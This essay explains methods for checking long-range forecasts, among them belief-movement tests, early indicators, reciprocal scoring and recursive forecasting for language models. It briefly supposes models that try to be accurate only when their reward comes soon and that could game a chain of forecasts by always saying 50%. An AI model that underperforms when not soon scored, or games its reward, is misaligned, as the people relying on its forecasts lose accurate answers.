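A forecast of an event in 2035 will change many times before then, and the pattern of changes is itself evidence about the forecaster. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, derived a test from the principle that people should change their minds only as much as they learn. They define two quantities:

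movement = the sum of the squared changes in the forecast,

uncertainty = p(1 − p), where p is the current forecast.

If a forecaster is rational, the squared changes in their forecast over any period should add up, on average, to the expected fall in uncertainty, where the uncertainty of a forecast p is p × (1 − p). If a forecast starts at 30% and the forecaster eventually learns the outcome, uncertainty falls from 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 to zero, so the squared changes should add up to 0.21 on average.

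The proof is short. A rational forecaster can't expect the next forecast to be higher or lower than the current one, because any expected change should already be in the forecast. The expected squared change at each step is therefore the expected square of the next forecast minus the square of the current one. When we add up all the steps, the squares in between cancel and leave

expected movement = E[p²] at the end − p² at the start.

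The final forecast is either 0 or 1, each of which equals its own square, so its expected square is the starting probability p. Subtracting p² gives the total, p(1 − p).

Augenblick and Rabin illustrate this with the chance of getting two heads from two coin tosses, which starts at 25%. If the first toss is tails, the chance drops to 0% and stays there, for a movement of 0.25² = 0.0625. If the first toss is heads, the chance rises to 50% and then goes to 0% or 100%, for a movement of 0.0625 + 0.25 = 0.3125. The average movement is 0.1875, which is 0.25 × 0.75.

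The rule holds over any period, so forecasts can be tested against it before the outcome is known. Suppose a forecaster revises a ten-year forecast every month, alternating between 30% and 40%, and starts and ends the year at 30%. The 12 squared changes add up to a movement of 0.12, but uncertainty has not fallen. If this happens on many questions, the forecaster is overreacting to news.

One question is almost never enough to show that a forecaster is updating irrationally. For a forecast that starts at 50%, the expected movement is 0.25, but by one of Augenblick and Rabin's proofs, it would have to exceed 2.69 before we could reject rational updating with 95% confidence. They recommend a simple statistical test across many forecasts, provided that their total movement is at least 3. If news about a ten-year question arrives evenly, a forecast that starts at 30% should have a movement of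 about 0.021 a year. Reaching 3 within a year would take about 143 such questions, and more if the same news affects many of them.

Random variation in a language model's answers is another problem. If each forecast includes independent noise with a standard deviation of five points, the noise adds 0.06 to the movement over 12 monthly revisions, nearly three times the 0.021 that the news should produce. Averaging many forecasts on each date would reduce the noise.

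Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to forecasts by more than 3,000 people on nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. Movement was 20% greater than the fall in uncertainty, and people whose forecasts moved too much on one question tended to have the same problem on others. In a large sports betting market, the two were almost equal after the researchers removed rapid price changes that looked like trading noise.

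Overreaction may be a greater danger at long range. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) found that people react too much to weak evidence and too little to strong evidence, in an experiment and in betting and financial markets. Most of this month's news is weak evidence about 2035, so a forecaster with this habit would keep changing a ten-year forecast for little reason.

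The movement test can't detect a forecast that is wrong from the start and never changes. Until the outcome arrives, the forecast's movement and its fall in uncertainty are both zero, so it passes. The test is better at detecting forecasts that swing back towards 50% than forecasts that drift steadily in one direction.

The same principle gives a simpler test for steady drift, because it implies that a rational forecaster's average change should be zero. The forecaster who gives five-year events a 70% chance when the true chance is 45% fails this test. After a year, about 11% of the events have happened, and the forecaster gives the rest a 62% chance of happening in the four years left. The average forecast, counting events that have happened as 100%, has fallen from 70% to 66%. A forecaster with the right hazard rate would start at 45% and still average 45% after a year.

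With about 40 independent questions, that four-point fall would be two standard errors from zero, so the drift reveals a large five-year error after one year. This works only because the hazard rate was already wrong in the first year. If the forecaster were wrong only about the fourth and fifth years, the average would stay level until then.

### Early indicators

Another approach is to score forecasters on events that resolve soon and should be related to the long-range outcome. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) suggests asking experts for sets of early indicators that are closely related to the outcome but not to each other. A set of indicators is less affected by chance than a single one.

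To choose between candidates, they propose asking skilled forecasters for the chance of the later event if the indicator happens and if it does not. They then calculate

evidence ratio = difference between the two average forecasts ÷ typical disagreement among the forecasters.

Their invented example concerns whether global economic growth will exceed 15% a year by 2045. Forecasters might put the chance at 45% if AI systems score above 70% on a programming test by 2030, and 10% if they don't. If the forecasters typically differ by ten points, the evidence ratio is 3.5. Whether the Boston Red Sox win the 2030 World Series makes no difference to the forecast, so the ratio for that question is about zero.

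A high evidence ratio shows only that forecasters think the indicator matters. To find out whether it does, researchers have to collect past cases in which both the indicator and the later outcome are known, and compare how often the outcome followed with and without the indicator. As with emergent constraints in climate science, some links between indicator and outcome will appear by chance, so researchers should test the indicators on cases they did not use to choose them.

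An excellent record of predicting even a genuine indicator may be weak evidence of long-range skill. Suppose a long-range event has a 20% chance of happening, and an early indicator appears in 60% of the cases where it later happens and 30% of those where it doesn't. Seeing the indicator raises the chance of the event to 33%, and not seeing it lowers the chance to 12.5%. A forecaster who could predict the indicator perfectly, but knew nothing else, would have a skill of only 0.06 on the event.

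The relationship between an indicator and an outcome may also weaken as the time between them grows, and Karger and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how quickly this happens. Checking an indicator for a 20-year outcome requires past cases that are at least 20 years old, so the shortage of independent periods is a problem here too.

### Scoring forecasters against each other

Karger and colleagues also propose reciprocal scoring, a method that needs no outcomes. Organizers randomly divide accurate forecasters into two separate teams, and each team predicts the other's median forecast. Organizers can score a forecast about 2050 as soon as both teams have answered.

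This only works if the best way to predict the other team's forecast is to work out the truth. The teams must not be able to communicate or agree on an easy answer such as 50%. If each team knows only that the other is skilled and trying to be accurate, its own best estimate should also be its best guess of the other team's forecast.

The evidence so far comes from short-range questions. Karger and colleagues cite their own 2021 experiment, in which people who predicted other forecasters' answers were often as accurate as people who predicted the events. They expect reciprocal scoring to hold up better than ordinary forecasting as the horizon lengthens, because people take more care when they will soon get a score, but they have no long-range results to support this.

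The main weakness, as Karger and colleagues point out, is that teams can agree because they share the same misconception. Suppose an event has a 40% chance of happening, but almost everyone believes the chance is 10%, so the other team's median is 10%. If forecasts are scored by their squared distance from that median, a forecast of 10% gets a perfect score of 0 and a forecast of 40% gets 0.09. Scoring against outcomes would reverse the ranking, with expected Brier scores of 0.33 for the 10% forecast and 0.24 for the 40% one.

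Reciprocal scoring can reward forecasters for sharing an error, even when they are skilled. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, it would have rewarded the superforecasters for staying close to a consensus that underestimated AI progress. The danger is probably greater for language models, because different models learn from much of the same text.

### Recursive forecasting

In April 2026, Arun proposed recursive forecasting for models that try to be accurate only when their reward comes soon. The method rewards each forecast according to how well it predicts the model's next forecast.

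For example, if an election is on 7 November, the model predicts on 7 August the forecast it will give on 7 September. In September it predicts its October forecast, and in October it predicts the election result. The developers score each forecast against the next one, and the October forecast against the result.

If every step is accurate on average, the whole chain is too. The August forecast equals the expected September forecast, which equals the expected October forecast, which equals the true chance given the model's information. Augenblick and Rabin use the same principle to test forecasters, and here it is used to reward them. The last step, which ties the October forecast to the true chance, is essential because without it a model could forecast 50% every month and get a perfect score.

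The proposal closely resembles temporal difference learning, a standard form of reinforcement learning that adjusts each estimate towards a later one without waiting for the final result. With no rewards along the way and no discounting of the future, the rule is

new forecast = old forecast + α × (next forecast − old forecast),

where α sets the size of the adjustment. If the model said 60% in August and 70% in September, and α is 0.1, training would move the August forecast to 61%. The difference is one of purpose. Temporal difference learning is a way to make a model better at its task, while Arun's aim is to give a capable model a reason to be accurate. Arun hopes that explaining the rewards to the model might help even before any training.

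Some errors, such as poor judgement about elections, affect the chain only once and need not grow as it lengthens, but a bias that enters at every step accumulates. Suppose the model always adds two points to its estimate of its next forecast. Its October forecast will be two points too high, its September forecast four and its August forecast six. Over five years of monthly forecasts, a bias of half a point would grow to 30 points. Arun notes that the growth is linear if the model expects a Brier score, but could be exponential with a logarithmic score.

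Arun argues that training should counteract the bias because biased forecasts consistently miss the next forecast in the same direction. If forecasts typically change by five points a month, detecting a bias of half a point at two standard errors would take about 400 comparisons. Following 34 questions for a year would provide enough if the changes were independent. A constant bias is fairly easy to find, but one that appears only in certain subjects or at certain horizons would take longer.

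Under this method, a five-year forecast would get a reward after a month, long before its outcome is known. The reward would come from another forecast, which no five-year outcome has ever corrected. Developers could use real outcomes sooner by training on questions at different stages. Questions about to close would improve one-month forecasts, which would then improve two-month forecasts, and so on up to five years. But if all the questions came from one year's news, they would reflect only that year's conditions, so the model might never learn how often a recession or a war upsets a five-year forecast.

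Arun writes that the method also requires developers to control the rewards until the final outcome, and the model to expect them to follow through. The forecasts must not influence the events they predict, as a published election forecast might. The post contains no experiments, so nobody yet knows whether the method works in practice.

Outcome-based training on past events has the same limit on its horizon as other hindcasts. A reader of Arun's post asked why developers shouldn't use this method, perhaps starting from an old collection of text to cover several years, but the limit would still apply.

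### When every forecaster makes the same mistake

Suppose every forecaster, human or AI, misjudges the hazard rate in the same way and gives a 70% chance to five-year events whose true chance is 45%. The last column of the table shows whether each method would reveal the error before the five years are over.

| Method | Does it detect incoherence? | Does it detect miscalibration? | Would it reveal the shared mistake? |
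|---|---|---|---|
| Logical checks | Yes | Only if it causes a contradiction | No |
| FutureSearch's review | Yes, including implausible combinations | Only if the reviewing model finds the forecasts implausible | No, if the reviewing model shares the assumption |
| Tests of updating | Only between forecasts made at different times | Partly, as news arrives | Yes, through the downward drift |
| Early indicators | No | Yes, for the indicators themselves | Yes, if the assumption also affects the indicators |
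| Reciprocal scoring | No | No | No, and it would penalize anyone who said 45% |
| Recursive forecasting | Only between successive forecasts | Yes, at the last step and partly before | Yes, as the forecasts keep falling |

Logical checks and reciprocal scoring use only the forecasts themselves, so they can give results the same day but can't reveal a mistaken belief that every forecaster holds. FutureSearch's review adds a second opinion, which helps only if the reviewing model has better judgement on that point. The methods that would reveal the mistake all compare forecasts with later events.

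All six methods would miss a different mistake for years. Suppose the hazard rate is 1% a month for the first three years, as everyone assumes, and then rises to 4% because of an unexpected change. The true five-year chance is then 74%, but the forecasters say 45%. During the first three years, their forecasts would be consistent and free of drift, and any indicators that resolved would match the predictions, unless the indicators gave some warning of the change.
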